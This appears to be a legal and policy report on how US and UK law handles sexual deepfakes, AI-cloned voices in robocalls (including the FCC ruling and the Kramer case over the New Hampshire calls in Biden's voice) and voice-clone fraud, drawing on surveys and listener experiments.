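*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a more recent survey of perpetration and viewing, which appeared in 2026. Umbach and a different group of colleagues questioned 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among other things, they asked how often participants had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. Some 18% had deliberately viewed a sexual deepfake,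 and 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share one, compared with 1.8% in the ten-country survey. This difference doesn't establish a rise, because the later survey included still pictures and the researchers chose countries with heavy traffic to deepfake pornography.

Estimates for children vary much more. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 child in 25 said someone had turned their picture into a sexual deepfake in the past year. In the United States, 36.3% of 557 teenagers in Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) said someone had made such an image of them without consent. Steel recruited through a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form let their child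 take part. Those families may have been unusual, so UNICEF's estimate is the safer guide, although it does not cover the United States.

### The wording of the early laws

Virginia acted first, by amending a law that already covered nude images "created by any means whatsoever". Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) expanded the definition of a victim to include someone whose picture was used to create or modify the image, if the maker meant to depict an actual person and that person is "recognizable". Prosecutors must also show that the accused shared or sold the image maliciously, "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate". The security company Sophos reported that the offence carried up to 12 months in prison and a $2,500 fine when the change took effect in July 2019.

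California instead let people sue. AB 602, the California Legislature's *Depiction of individual using digital or electronic technology* (2019), covers sexual material that uses digital technology to "realistically depict" someone naked or in a sexual act they did not perform. A person who made and disclosed the material is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the subject did not consent. Someone who passes on material they did not make is liable only if they actually knew. A successful claimant could choose between damages for their actual loss and a statutory award of $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A later amendment raised the two upper limits to $50,000 and $250,000, according to the Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621*.

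New York created a similar civil claim in 2020 and extended its criminal law to fakes in 2023. The crime requires intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare, and covers images altered "in a realistic manner". In 2023, Texas's SB 1361 made it a crime to knowingly produce or electronically distribute a sexual "deep fake video" without the subject's consent. The statute defined such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen.

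The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, if that person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The definition of a photograph or film includes computer-made images that appear to be one. A 2015 English law had covered real private sexual images but excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them.

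| Law | Forbidden act | Mental element | Realism requirement | Label as a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 (crime) | Sharing or selling | Malice and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | None, but the person must be recognisable | Not mentioned |
| California, 2019 (civil claim) | Disclosing | Knowledge of non-consent; for makers, "should have known" is enough | Yes | Expressly excluded |
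| New York, 2020 (civil claim) | Sharing or publishing | Knew or should have known of non-consent | Yes | Expressly excluded |
| New York, 2023 (crime) | Sharing or publishing | Intent to harm the victim's welfare | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Texas, 2023 (crime) | Making or distributing a video | Knowing act; video made with intent to deceive | Must appear to show a real person | Not mentioned, but a label suggests no intent to deceive |
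| England and Wales, 2023 (crime) | Sharing | Deliberate act, without reasonable belief in consent | Must appear to be a photograph or film | Not mentioned |

Virginia's law is unusually broad because it doesn't require the image to be realistic. It could cover a crude cut-and-paste nude, and perhaps even a cartoon based on a politician's photograph. The main protection for satirists is the requirement of malice, since they can say that they meant to criticise the politician and not to harass anyone. California and New York protect political expression more directly in their civil laws, with exceptions for matters of legitimate public concern and works of political or newsworthy value. Under California's law, a sexual image isn't newsworthy merely because the person in it is a public figure.

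A bad motive can be hard to prove. In the three-country survey that Hedrih describes, people who had shared sexual deepfakes most often said they did it for fun or as a joke, and only 26% said they wanted to destroy the victim's reputation. Some of the others may have been making excuses, and a court could still find that a cruel joke was meant to humiliate. But where a law requires intent to harm, they can argue that they had none. England's basic offence does not require that intent, though motive can increase the penalty, to a maximum of two years in prison for someone who shares an image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification.

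Texas's requirement of intent to deceive came from a definition the state had also used in a 2019 law on election videos, where the worry is that voters will believe something false. California also passed an election law in 2019, but it treated election videos and sexual deepfakes differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) pointed out that a disclaimer could protect the maker of an altered election video in California, but not the maker of a sexual deepfake.

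### A private fake and a labelled post

In the first of the six example cases, a man makes a realistic fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself. He commits no offence under the Virginia, New York or English laws, which all require sharing. A claim under California's law also fails, because the maker must both create the material and intentionally disclose it. Of these jurisdictions, only Texas had a law that covered making a fake without sharing it, and that law covered only videos. Even if he had made a video, prosecutors would have struggled to say whom he intended to deceive if nobody else was going to see it. Lawmakers in South Korea and later in England dealt with private creation more directly.

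In the second case, he posts the picture with the label "AI-generated". His colleague could sue in California or New York, where a disclaimer does not excuse him. In England he would probably be guilty of the basic offence, because the picture still looks like a photograph and she has not agreed to its publication. A Virginia prosecutor would have to prove malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate her, and a New York prosecutor an intent to harm her. Under the Texas law of 2023 he would have had two good defences: the picture was not a video, and he had told viewers it was artificial.

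### Four accounts of the wrong

The differences between these laws match a disagreement among scholars about what makes a sexual deepfake wrong. The legal scholar Danielle Citron treats it as a violation of sexual privacy, which she defines as the norms that govern access to people's intimate lives and information about them. She argues that a fake can violate sexual privacy even though the body shown is not the subject's, because its maker takes control of the subject's sexual identity and shows it to others. She told Ajder and colleagues that such videos can make it hard for women to stay online, keep a job and feel safe.

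Citron's account explains the labelled post well. The colleague had a right to decide whether people at work would see her in a sexual way, and the post took that decision from her despite the caption. The private fake is harder to explain as a violation of privacy, because the man has learned nothing true about her body and nobody else has seen the image. Citron could reply that a woman's sexual identity is hers to define even in private, but the argument would then depend more on control over how she is represented than on access to her intimate life.

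The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter bases her argument on that kind of control. She argues that deepfakes are not always wrong, but that people have a moral right not to have realistic digital versions of their face or voice show them in ways they would not accept. She judges a particular deepfake by whether its subject would object, whether it deceives viewers and why its maker created it. The colleague would object to the private fake, so the man has probably wronged her even if she never finds out. Labelling the post would stop it from deceiving viewers, but she would still object to it.

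De Ruiter's account is very broad as a basis for law, since it also covers the realistic bikini picture in the third example case. A legislature that adopted it would still have to explain why its law singled out nudity and sex, and would probably rely on Citron's point that sexual exposure does unusual damage.

The philosopher Kirkpatrick borrows a thought experiment about a secret deepfake from Carl Öhman, who describes the private case as a dilemma. Most people believe that making pornography of someone without her consent is wrong, but most also believe that a private sexual fantasy about her is permissible. If nobody else ever sees the deepfake, it is hard to say how it differs morally from the fantasy. Öhman's solution is to judge the act as part of a wider practice in which men use such images to degrade women, rather than in isolation.

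That may justify disapproval of the private fake, but it is an uncomfortable basis for convicting someone, because criminal law normally punishes people for what they did, not for taking part in a practice that does harm elsewhere. The three-country survey also complicates the argument. People who had shared sexual deepfakes more often reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%). Döring and Le (2026) argue that women still suffer more, because sexual double standards make a fabricated image more damaging to a woman's reputation. Öhman's dilemma no longer applies once the man posts his picture, because other people can then see it, unlike a fantasy.

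Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, two British legal scholars, prefer the term image-based sexual abuse, which covers both making and sharing sexual images without consent. They place it on a continuum with other forms of sexual violence. Their approach focuses on the lack of consent rather than the secrecy of the image, so it doesn't matter whether the accused wanted to hurt anyone or whether viewers believed the picture. Under this approach, a sexual deepfake posted without consent is plainly abuse even if it is labelled as fake.

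McGlynn and Rackley's definition also includes fakes that the maker keeps private, but the reason is less clear. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue that creating a sexual deepfake violates sexual autonomy and integrity, and that many victims experience it as an assault. They add that the tools are so easy to use that all women and girls live with the threat. The argument about victims' experience applies only if the victim finds out, and the argument about the threat is more about how available the tools are than about what one man does with one picture. Autonomy is the better reason to include private fakes, and on this point McGlynn and Toparlak are close to de Ruiter.

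Few of these arguments mention the performers in the original pornographic films, who are also victims because they have not consented to someone putting a new face on their bodies. Döring and Le say that the performers' perspective is largely absent from academic and public debate. The problem does not arise in the same way when a computer generates the whole body.

### Whether a label removes the harm

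In the first of three studies, Kugler and Pace found that a label made deepfakes seem less harmful only if they were non-sexual. Respondents also overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for people who made pornographic deepfakes without consent. They were more tolerant of non-pornographic deepfakes that did not show defamatory conduct such as illegal drug use.

This pattern suggests that people see two kinds of harm. A fake video of a man taking drugs harms him mainly because viewers may believe it, so labeling it as fake removes much of the harm. A pornographic fake also sexualizes him in front of an audience he did not choose, which harms him even if no one believes it is real. The result supports California's rule on disclaimers and makes Texas's focus on deception look misplaced.

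In a follow-up study, respondents wanted both civil and criminal liability for creating deepfakes. In another study, respondents considered making and sharing a sexual deepfake just as harmful as sharing a real intimate image, and slightly more blameworthy. This may be because someone has to fabricate a deepfake, whereas a former partner may already have the real picture.

The ten-country survey had the opposite result on that comparison. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents to rate acts from −2 (definitely not a crime) to 2 (definitely a crime). Respondents rated sharing real images without consent 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes of ordinary people, and secretly filming someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. The conflicting results might come from the question asked, since people can think two acts equally harmful and still want the police to concentrate on one.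 Many respondents were also unfamiliar with deepfake pornography, and only 28% said they knew even a little about it.

Both surveys nevertheless found strong objections to sexual deepfakes, and respondents in all ten countries firmly rejected the idea that people shouldn't be upset by one. Respondents rated sharing a deepfake 0.68 points more deserving of punishment than watching one, and paying someone to make it as worse than making it oneself. Umbach and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people saw more harm in a deepfake that was shared than in one kept for private sexual use. Public opinion therefore supports prosecuting the labelled post more strongly than prosecuting the private fake.

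Later experiments have mostly studied other questions. Eaton (2025) studied how a victim's gender and race affect judgements of blame and harm, while Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, examined how people's views change with who the victim is, their relationship to the maker and how the image is used. The finding about labels still depends heavily on Kugler and Pace's American respondents. It also reflects the opinions of observers, not what happens to the person depicted. A label might help that person a little if it persuades an employer that the picture is fake, but it cannot help once someone copies the picture without the caption, which takes a few seconds.

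### Extending privacy or replacing it

Courts had upheld laws on real intimate images partly because those laws protected private facts, and a fake contains none. Legislators who wanted to cover fakes could broaden the idea of privacy or find another basis for the law. California broadened it with AB 602, an act "relating to privacy" that put the new claim in the Civil Code beside the existing one for real intimate images. The change was needed because, as the Daily Journal notes, privacy claims have often excluded deepfake pornography because it is synthetic.

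New York's criminal law shows more clearly what has to change for a law on real images to cover fakes. The 2019 version applied only to real images and required that the victim had reasonably expected the picture to remain private, which no fake could satisfy. When legislators added fakes in 2023, they replaced that condition with a requirement that the accused knew, or should have known, that the victim did not consent to publication. They kept the requirement of intent to harm.

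Dropping the expectation-of-privacy condition makes a law harder to defend constitutionally, since Vermont's highest court had treated that expectation as essential to the state's interest. Without it, a state must rely on some other injury, such as humiliation or lost work. Kugler and Pace do this when they argue from the harm the public sees in sexual deepfakes. Their surveys are useful evidence that many people recognise the injury, but a court applying strict scrutiny would want evidence from victims as well.

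Pascale (2023) proposes that courts treat non-consensual deepfake pornography as unprotected speech, which would let Congress simply ban it. This is unlikely to succeed because the Supreme Court requires a long tradition of prohibition, and these images became common only after 2017. Preminger and Kugler (2024) instead analyse deepfakes as a special use of a person's likeness. That fits the facts better than disclosure does, since the maker of a deepfake really has used someone else's face. But likeness law developed around advertising and would need to be extended to cover makers who sell nothing.

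The safest American statute would cover only realistic sexual images of an identifiable person, require proof of harm or intent to harm, and exempt matters of public concern. Each of these limits makes the law easier to defend but leaves some victims without a remedy. The UK Parliament could more easily leave motive out of its basic offence, because Article 10 requires proportionality rather than strict scrutiny.

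## Cloned voices and the robocall rule of 2024

The main US rule on cloned voices in phone calls applies regardless of what the caller says, unlike laws on sexual deepfakes, which depend on what an image shows. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Less than three weeks earlier, thousands of people in New Hampshire had received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary.

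### Consent and the kind of voice

The TCPA bans calls to home lines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has given "prior express consent" or an exemption applies. A similar rule covers mobile phones and emergency lines, and also restricts calls from automatic dialling systems. Either the voice or the dialling system is enough for this second rule to apply, so a caller who uses an artificial voice to reach a mobile phone needs consent even if they dialled the number by hand.

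The robocall rule applies whether or not the message is true or the voice fools anyone. Congress found that people consider automated and prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". A senator who records the correct polling hours and sends the recording to mobile phones without consent can therefore break the law, but this rule does not cover a live caller who lies about the hours in their own voice.

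The caller needs consent from the person who receives the call, not from the person whose voice it has cloned. If an actor licenses a clone of her voice to a company, the company still needs consent from everyone it calls. If the company clones her voice without asking but calls only customers who have agreed to such calls, this rule does not protect her. The TCPA protects people from unwanted calls, and has little to do with the authority over one's own voice that Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake violates.

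People who receive unlawful calls can sue. The damages are $500 per violation, which a court can triple to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly (Tifft, 2025, *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*). State attorneys general can also bring cases.

### Why the rule survives free-speech challenges

A judge can apply the TCPA's basic restriction without examining the message, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on lying. In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), a federal appeals court treated the restriction on calls to homes as content-neutral and upheld it.

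Congress weakened that defence in 2015 by exempting calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones sued, arguing that the law now favoured one subject over others and that the whole restriction was therefore invalid. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six Supreme Court justices agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment. But seven justices held that the remedy was to remove the exemption and keep the restriction, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

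In *Barr*, Justice Kavanaugh rejected the argument that Congress had stopped caring about privacy when it exempted debt collectors, which helps anyone defending the TCPA. But he wrote for only a plurality, and the justices disagreed about how strictly to test the exemption. The court also did not consider AI voices or a law aimed only at them.

The decision also makes it risky for legislators to target particular messages. In 2015 another appeals court struck down a South Carolina law because it restricted automated calls only if they were commercial or political. A state law that banned cloned voices only in calls about elections would probably face strict scrutiny too, even though it would restrict less speech than the TCPA does.

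### The calls in Biden's voice

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the New Hampshire message himself. The FCC order that later fined him, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), describes how he arranged the calls. On the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024, he emailed the script to an acquaintance, who sent back two versions in an imitation of Biden's voice less than 80 minutes later. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because he considered it the president's signature phrase. The message told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", as if they could not vote in both the primary and the general election.

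Kramer also had the calls display a false number, which belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. Kramer told investigators that people were more likely to answer a call from a New Hampshire number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls for him, far fewer than the roughly 25,000 he had first requested. The message gave Sullivan's number as the one to call to stop further calls, and she had to leave a restaurant that evening to deal with the callers.

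When the news broke on Monday, Kramer sent the man who had made the recording a link to an article, with the comment "Shhhhhhh". Kramer admitted responsibility only in late February, after the man spoke to reporters. He then said he had wanted to provoke new regulation, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. The FCC still found that he had intended to deceive voters, because he had designed every part of the call to make the lie believable.

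### What the FCC decided

The FCC began an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, two months before Kramer's message went out. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), released on 8 February, is a declaratory ruling, which explains how an agency reads an existing law. Congress had not defined "artificial" in the TCPA, and the commissioners reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". They applied the same reasoning to AI voices that imitate nobody in particular, and added that a call that plays an AI recording also uses a prerecorded voice. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

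The FCC ruled that companies cannot avoid the consent requirement by claiming that a system able to hold a conversation is equivalent to a live agent. It relied on its 2020 decision about soundboards, which let a human agent choose recorded clips to play during a call. The agent's presence does not exempt such a call, because the person called still hears a recording. By the same reasoning, someone who types replies for a cloned voice to speak is using an artificial voice.

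The ruling is less clear about software that changes a caller's own voice as they talk. The listener hears an imitation, but a person is speaking the words. JD Supra summarises the test as whether a real person is speaking in real time, which could leave such calls outside the act. The FCC could argue that what the listener hears is still artificial, but its main reason for calling a voice artificial fits this case poorly.

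Callers who use AI voices must follow the rules that already applied to recorded voices. They need express consent, which must be in writing if the call advertises or sells something. They must say at the start who is responsible for the call, and sales calls must also let people opt out of future calls. Emergency calls need no consent. The FCC also exempts some calls to home lines, including those from political campaigns, though these callers must still let people opt out.

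Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, said in her statement on the ruling that calls simulating a human voice are illegal unless the caller has obtained prior express consent. The ruling was widely reported as a ban on AI calls, an impression the FCC encouraged with the less exact title of its news release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out at the time that the FCC had not banned the use of AI.

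### Honest calls and other channels

A dental practice that uses an AI voice to call patients with appointment reminders needs their consent or an exemption, even if the voice begins by explaining that it is artificial. The FCC acknowledged that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy people, but said the TCPA lets people decide for themselves whether to receive them.

The TCPA is also much too narrow to be a general law on voice clones. It regulates telephone calls, so it probably does not cover a cloned voice in a video meeting joined through a link or in a voice message sent through a chat app. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim over a text message containing a video because the recipient had to choose to play it. The recipient of a recorded voice message usually has to make the same choice. The listener might be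 as thoroughly deceived as on the phone, but would have to rely on fraud law or some other claim.

### Fines, an acquittal and a civil judgment

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying Sullivan's number, not for cloning Biden's voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Officials checked 3,000 of the calls and charged a base penalty of $1,000 for each. They doubled the total because Kramer's conduct was deliberate and egregious and caused substantial harm. The cloned voice helped prove his intent and justify the increase, but he would have broken the same law if a human mimic had recorded the message.

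Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put some of the calls onto the public network, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully in an August 2024 settlement with the FCC (*In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC*, 2024). US carriers rate each call by how much they know about the caller and the caller's right to use the number. Lingo had given its highest rating to 3,978 of the calls without checking for itself that Kramer could use Sullivan's number, relying instead on assurances from a corporate customer of 16 years. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the FCC had not accused either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA's robocall restrictions.

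New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so we cannot know whether these arguments persuaded them. But his lawyers could make both arguments only because the state laws required a real election and a real candidate, which the TCPA does not.

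A civil case produced the only finding that Kramer had violated the TCPA. Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes participation in elections, sued him, Lingo and two companies that had helped place the calls. They sued under the TCPA, the federal Voting Rights Act and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. The two companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the message was at most misinformation and that it had misled none of the three voters, who had all recognised it as fake and voted anyway.

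In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire rejected this. It held that the Voting Rights Act forbids even unsuccessful attempts to intimidate voters, and that a warning about losing one's vote in November could be such an attempt. The TCPA claim did not require the voters to show any threat or deception.

The companies had a better argument that all three voters had received the call on a landline, where campaign calls may be exempt from the consent requirement. The judge found that the companies could not use this exemption because exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out, and this one sent people to Sullivan. He did not decide whether a fake message from a president counts as a campaign call.

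Lingo settled in March 2025. The two calling companies settled in May. They acknowledged that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters" and agreed to a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*.

Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the court treated the allegations against him as true. A magistrate judge found him liable on all four claims in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). She explained that his acquittal did not prevent this, because the claims arose under different laws and required a lower standard of proof. She recommended $7,500 for each voter, which was $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted willfully.

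The court entered judgment against him in November 2025 and barred him from making such calls anywhere in the United States. One term of the recommended order forbids him to make automated election calls that convincingly imitate anyone's speech without that person's consent. The order therefore protects the person imitated, which the TCPA does not.

Nobody argued Kramer's side in the case, and a later defendant could still raise every defence he gave up. An official of the League of Women Voters was therefore generous in calling the ruling a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by December 2025 Kramer had refused to pay the FCC's fine and planned to defy the court's order as well.

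### The voting call and the bail call

The sixth example case is an automated call that uses a candidate's cloned voice to tell people not to vote. If it goes to mobile phones without consent, it breaks the TCPA even if the caller displays a genuine number. If it goes only to landlines, the caller might claim the exemption for campaign calls, but would have to offer a proper opt-out and state at the beginning who was responsible for the call, which would reveal the impersonation if done honestly.

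The candidate's own campaign would face the same rules if it used an authorised clone to urge everyone to vote. Because the law applies regardless of the message, it can stop the fake call without a court having to decide what counts as voter suppression, but it also restricts political speech that deceives nobody.

In the fifth case, a fraudster dials a number by hand and asks for bail money in the cloned voice of the victim's grandson. The TCPA covers calls that use an artificial voice, even if they are dialled by hand. If software speaks words that the fraudster has typed, the call is probably covered, and the victim has certainly not consented to it. If software disguises the fraudster's own voice as he talks, he can argue that the voice is not artificial because a person is speaking.

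The TCPA adds little to fraud law in either version. A grandparent who has lost thousands of dollars could claim at most $1,500 for the call under the act, and only after finding the caller. The grandson's consent is irrelevant under the act, so it does not treat the misuse of his voice as a wrong to him. The rule is more useful against companies that carry large numbers of calls, because they are easier to find and have money to pay. But they are liable only if they were closely involved in the calls or knowingly allowed unlawful ones.

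### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

The FCC's reading of "artificial" lost some of its legal force in June 2025 because of a lawsuit over fax advertisements. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued the medical supplier McKesson under the TCPA over unsolicited faxes, some of which recipients received through online fax services. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the act. The trial judge considered himself bound by that decision and ruled for McKesson on the faxes received online, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

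In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case is not bound by the FCC's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The judge must interpret the act independently while giving the agency's view respect. A company sued over an AI call can therefore argue that the FCC misread the word "artificial", and judges in different parts of the country may reach different conclusions.

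Companies would be unwise to rely on that argument. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) advises them that they still need consent. The ordinary meaning of "artificial" easily covers a computer-generated voice. In 2023, before the FCC issued its ruling, the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence".

Judges have used their new freedom mostly in cases about text messages. In February 2026 a federal court in Georgia, looking at the question with "fresh eyes", held that texts are not telephone calls because they did not exist when Congress passed the TCPA in 1991. In July the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result for claims under the do-not-call rules, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*. This approach threatens the ruling on AI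 voices less, because computers could already produce speech in 1991, although they could not yet imitate a particular person convincingly.

Other parts of the 2024 ruling are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A federal court in Maryland has rejected the FCC's stricter requirement of written consent (Kelley Drye, 2026), so AI sales calls may be easier to make lawfully in some places. The FCC's treatment of live agents depends on its earlier reasoning about soundboards, which a judge might not accept. The exemptions are probably safer because Congress expressly authorized the FCC to create them for home lines.

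The judgment against Kramer came after *McLaughlin* but did little to settle the meaning of "artificial". The magistrate judge quoted the TCPA itself in finding him liable and did not rely on the FCC's AI ruling. Kramer's message was also prerecorded, so the result would have been the same if Biden had recorded the script himself. A call in which an AI system generates each reply live would better test the meaning of "artificial", because a court could not rely on the word "prerecorded".

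### The proposed definition of an AI-generated call

The FCC (2024) proposed more specific rules that August, including a definition of an "AI-generated call" as one that uses computational technology or machine learning to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text, for the person called. Manatt's *FCC Proposes AI Regulations* lists predictive algorithms and large language models among the technologies in the definition. Callers would have had to disclose any use of an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. The FCC also looked for ways to protect AI tools that help people with disabilities use the telephone.

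According to the National Law Review, the definition was broad, and the FCC asked whether it was needed, since the TCPA already covered artificial voices. The duty to disclose would have made more difference than the definition, because someone who has agreed to automated calls from a bank might still want to know whether the voice belongs to a person.

The FCC had adopted neither proposal by October 2025, when its three commissioners voted unanimously to consider loosening other TCPA rules. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) describes plans to "simplify, streamline, or eliminate" rules that the agency considered outdated or possibly harmful to consumers. One plan would change the phone number that callers must give in prerecorded messages, including those that use cloned voices.

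## Fraud and forged-likeness laws, 2024 to 2026

The TCPA adds little to ordinary fraud law when a fraudster clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money. New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania passed laws in 2025 that address such calls more directly, and members of Congress have proposed heavier federal penalties. Prosecutors may not have needed any of these measures, because lying to get money was already a crime.

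### The bail call under ordinary fraud law

The main federal offence is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the accused took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying, and intended to defraud. The lie must be material, meaning it could influence the victim's decision. A call or other electronic message must also have crossed a state or national border as part of the scheme.

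The fifth example case meets almost all of these conditions. The caller pretends to be the grandson and invents an arrest, and either lie could persuade a grandparent to pay. Asking for money based on that story is good evidence of intent. The call might not cross a border, since he and the grandparent may live in the same state, but then state theft law applies. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that wire fraud does not require the victim to have relied on the lie or lost anything, so the caller is guilty even if the grandparent hangs up.

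The UK's Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes fraud by false representation an offence. A person commits it by dishonestly making a representation that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or expose someone else to a loss. The representation can be implied, so imitating the grandson's voice could be enough even if the caller never gives a name. The offence is complete once the caller speaks, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The act also covers representations made to machines, such as a cloned voice played to a bank's automated voice check.

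Neither offence depends on AI, and a human mimic who made the same call would be just as guilty.

US federal law also adds two years in prison to a wire fraud sentence for aggravated identity theft, which applies if the fraudster knowingly used someone else's "means of identification", such as a name or a voice print. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this penalty to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime. The misuse is plainly central in the bail call, but the penalty does not give the grandson a claim of his own, and wire fraud law treats the grandparent as the victim.

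### What listeners can and cannot hear

One argument for a special law is that voice clones deceive people more easily than older tricks did. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners usually mistook a clone for the real speaker. The researchers made each clone from a speaker's answers to just two prompts, and the people who compared pairs of voices did not know that some were artificial. However, only 27% of them accepted every clone they heard as the real speaker, while 59% accepted every pair of genuine recordings of one speaker as a match.

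The listeners who judged single clips mistook about a third of the real voices for AI, even though they knew that some voices were artificial and had heard examples of both kinds. Most clips were short, averaging about five seconds. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones.

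Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The advice is sensible but tentative because the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from the effect of spontaneity.

The experiments in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used clones made from about four minutes of speech. In one, 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less natural than they would on the phone. A second experiment had a similar result, 70% for clones and 72% for real voices.

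In a more recent test, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026, *Can You Tell It's AI?*) used scripts from scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, lotteries and prizes. They played 16 short clips to 22 people, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. That is worse than guessing, partly because most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, and the artificial voices did not imitate anyone in particular. The results show that people can confuse human and AI voices, but they don't measure how often a grandparent would fall for a clone of a relative's voice.

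It is unclear whether older people are worse at detecting AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which they were worse, but Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone would send money. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people complied with scam calls despite being suspicious, so detection may matter less than it seems. The experiments do undermine one possible defence of existing law, that people can protect themselves by listening carefully. Barrington and colleagues add that their participants were concentrating on the voices, while someone who thinks a relative is in jail probably is not.

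### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) draws on complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints in 2025 and about 4% of losses, or $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-related scams in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. This was about six times as much as victims lost to distress-call scams.

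The label "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. It could cover someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. It also does not separate voice clones from fake profiles or emails written by a chatbot. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams never realise that AI was involved, so their complaints don't get the label. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

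Above all, the figures don't show how much of the money victims would have lost without AI. Impersonation scams cost people a great deal with or without it. Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints the FBI received about criminals posing as government officials mentioned AI. Victims aged 60 or over reported 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of losses from all the crimes in the report, so the figures give little support to the idea that AI fraud falls especially heavily on older people.

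### What a separate law could add

Supporters of a separate law first cite the scale of AI fraud. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes a growing concern in Washington that traditional fraud laws no longer match the speed and reach of AI scams. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each looking different to the victim. This scale is a good reason to hire more investigators and improve fraud controls at banks, but a weaker reason to create a new offence, because prosecutors can already charge each fraudulent call separately and federal sentences rise with the amount of money involved.

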